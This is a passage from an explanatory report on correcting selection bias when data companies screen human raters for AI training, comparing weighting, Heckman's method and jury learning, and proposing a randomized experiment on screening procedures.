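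This was a favorable test, because the researchers knew which of the two types each simulated person belonged to, and that type was the only source of bias. Weights used in practice rely on traits such as age, which may predict taste poorly.

The weighting experiment by Sana and colleagues is the closest equivalent with real preference data. The weighted model's small lead over the unweighted one grew with model size. On a score that gives each model one point for every competitor it beats, the lead was 0.038 at 1 billion parameters, 0.045 at 3 billion and 0.076 at 8 billion. A model trained only on 230 raters PRISM had marked as representative of the United States did better than the weighted model, but like the panel's model, it was trained on a smaller set of comparisons repeated more often.

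Weighting corrects much less of the error when the recorded traits explain only part of the selection. Suppose the screen in the coffee example also favors sociable people, and among those who pass, 70 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second prefer the coffee note, instead of 60 and 38 percent. Support in the selected pool is then 61.2 percent. Weighting by group lowers it to 59 percent, but support among all applicants is 49 percent, so more than four-fifths of the error remains.

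*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured a similar shortfall in tests of models' written reasoning. Such tests may include only the problems that a model answered correctly. The measured rate was about 58 percent on those problems but 50.7 percent on all problems. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps closed only 23 or 34 percent of the gap, depending on how the researchers estimated the weights. The subject is far from hiring, but the case is useful because the true rate was known.

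### Correcting for traits nobody recorded

Heckman's method tries to correct for unrecorded traits by modeling selection and outcomes together. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) compared it with weighting on simulated data in which an unrecorded factor affected selection and was strongly correlated with the outcome. Each method produced ranges meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes. The table shows how often the ranges contained the outcome for the kinds of cases that selection usually excluded.

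| Method | Outcomes inside the range |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% |
| Weighting with exact selection probabilities | 43.1% |
| Heckman's method with an instrument | 88.9% |
| Heckman's method without an instrument | 40.3% |

Weighting made matters worse even though it used the exact probabilities of selection given people's recorded traits. It gave the most weight to the selected cases that had been least likely to get in, and those were the most unusual in the unrecorded factor. In hiring, for example, a halting speaker may pass an interview because of exceptional confidence, and giving that person's judgments extra weight does not make those judgments typical of halting speakers.

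An *instrument* is something that affects whether people are selected but not the outcome of interest. Without one, the method relies on assumptions about the shape of the data. The last row comes from a separate simulation with no instrument, in which the uncorrected figure was 28.8 percent. Howe also applied the method to published AI benchmark scores, which also lacked an instrument. In eight of 13 analyses, it estimated a perfect correlation between the unrecorded influences on selection and on the outcome, a sign that it had failed.

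Data companies could create a good instrument by varying the pass mark at random, for example by requiring 60 points from half the applicants and 70 from the other half. The pass mark would not change anyone's taste in notes, so differences between the two admitted groups would show how taste varies with the score. They would still have to assume that the pattern continues among people who score far below 60. Random admission avoids that assumption because it admits some of those people.

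Heckman's method can change conclusions substantially. Barry and colleagues describe a study of intelligence test scores in which only 3 of 11 genetic associations remained significant after correction, and the estimated effects shrank by an average of 15 percent. Nobody knew the true effects in that case. In AI training, the method can adjust an estimate of what people prefer, but it cannot supply the demonstrations that rejected applicants would have written.

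### Modeling raters individually

Weighting treats everyone in a group alike. *Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead predicts how each person in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions, as if selecting a jury. In the coffee example, a jury drawn equally from the two groups would show 49 percent support for the coffee note, the same figure as post-stratification gives. With jury learning, however, the developer can change the jury for each kind of question without collecting new judgments.

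Later methods use information about groups differently. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) developed a training procedure that prioritizes the groups the model currently serves worst. To help distinguish carelessness from dissent, *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while allowing different groups to have different correct answers. A rater who prefers formal notes would no longer look incompetent if most of their group shared the preference.

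*NUTMEG* needs a group label for every annotator. Developers can ask annotators about their background or infer groups from their answers. Inferring groups avoids a questionnaire, but developers could mistake annotators who share a misunderstanding for a cultural group. An annotator whose taste is rare within their group may still look unreliable.

All these methods need enough judgments from each person or group. Community Alignment suits them unusually well, because at least ten people judged the same answers in more than 2,500 cases, and 44 percent of judgments include a written explanation. But if a model is trained without judgments from people who failed an interview, its predictions of their judgments are only guesses, and a jury made up of those predictions could falsely appear to represent them.

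### An experiment on the whole chain

The corrections above estimate how screening changed a pool. To measure its effect on a model, researchers would have to randomly assign applicants to different screens and train a model on each resulting pool. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest precedent is *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five task layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. People called 51.6 percent of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 59.0 percent when they judged a whole batch for offensiveness before going through it again for hate speech. The researchers then trained a model ten times on the labels from each layout. The models' average accuracy at spotting offensive tweets, giving equal weight to offensive and harmless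 ones, ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 percent. Because layout alone can cause such differences, an experiment on screening has to use the same layout for everyone.

Such an experiment could assign each applicant to one of four procedures:

| Procedure | What it adds to the one above |
|---|---|
| Brief sign-up, then a lottery | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| AI interview, then a lottery among those who finish | Dropout caused by the interview |
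| AI interview, then the highest scorers | Selection by the software's scores |
| AI interview and agreement screen, then the highest scorers | Selection by agreement |

Everyone admitted would compare the same pairs of answers under the same guidelines, pay and time limits. The researchers would take the same number of judgments from each person and train copies of one starting model with identical settings, including β. In a parallel experiment, people could write demonstrations for the same prompts.

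Researchers would need more than one pool per procedure, because even pools chosen in the same way would produce somewhat different models. Suppose models trained on different pools from the same procedure typically vary by 3 percentage points on some test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect of the screen, researchers would need about 17 separate pools for each procedure. For a 6-point effect, six would be enough. Retraining on the same pool's data with a different random seed would not count as another pool.

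The tests should cover both values and skills. Members of the target population could choose between the models' notes about barking dogs without knowing which procedure produced each model. Specialists could check whether the notes state the noise rules correctly. A screen might improve accuracy and also make the tone more formal, and a single overall score could hide both effects.

The same experiment could test the corrections. Researchers could weight the judgments of the people who passed the AI interview to match all applicants on recorded traits, train another model on them, and measure how much closer it came to the models trained on lottery pools. If weighting removed most of the difference, data companies could keep their screens and adjust the data afterward, but if it removed only a quarter, they would have to change whom they admit.
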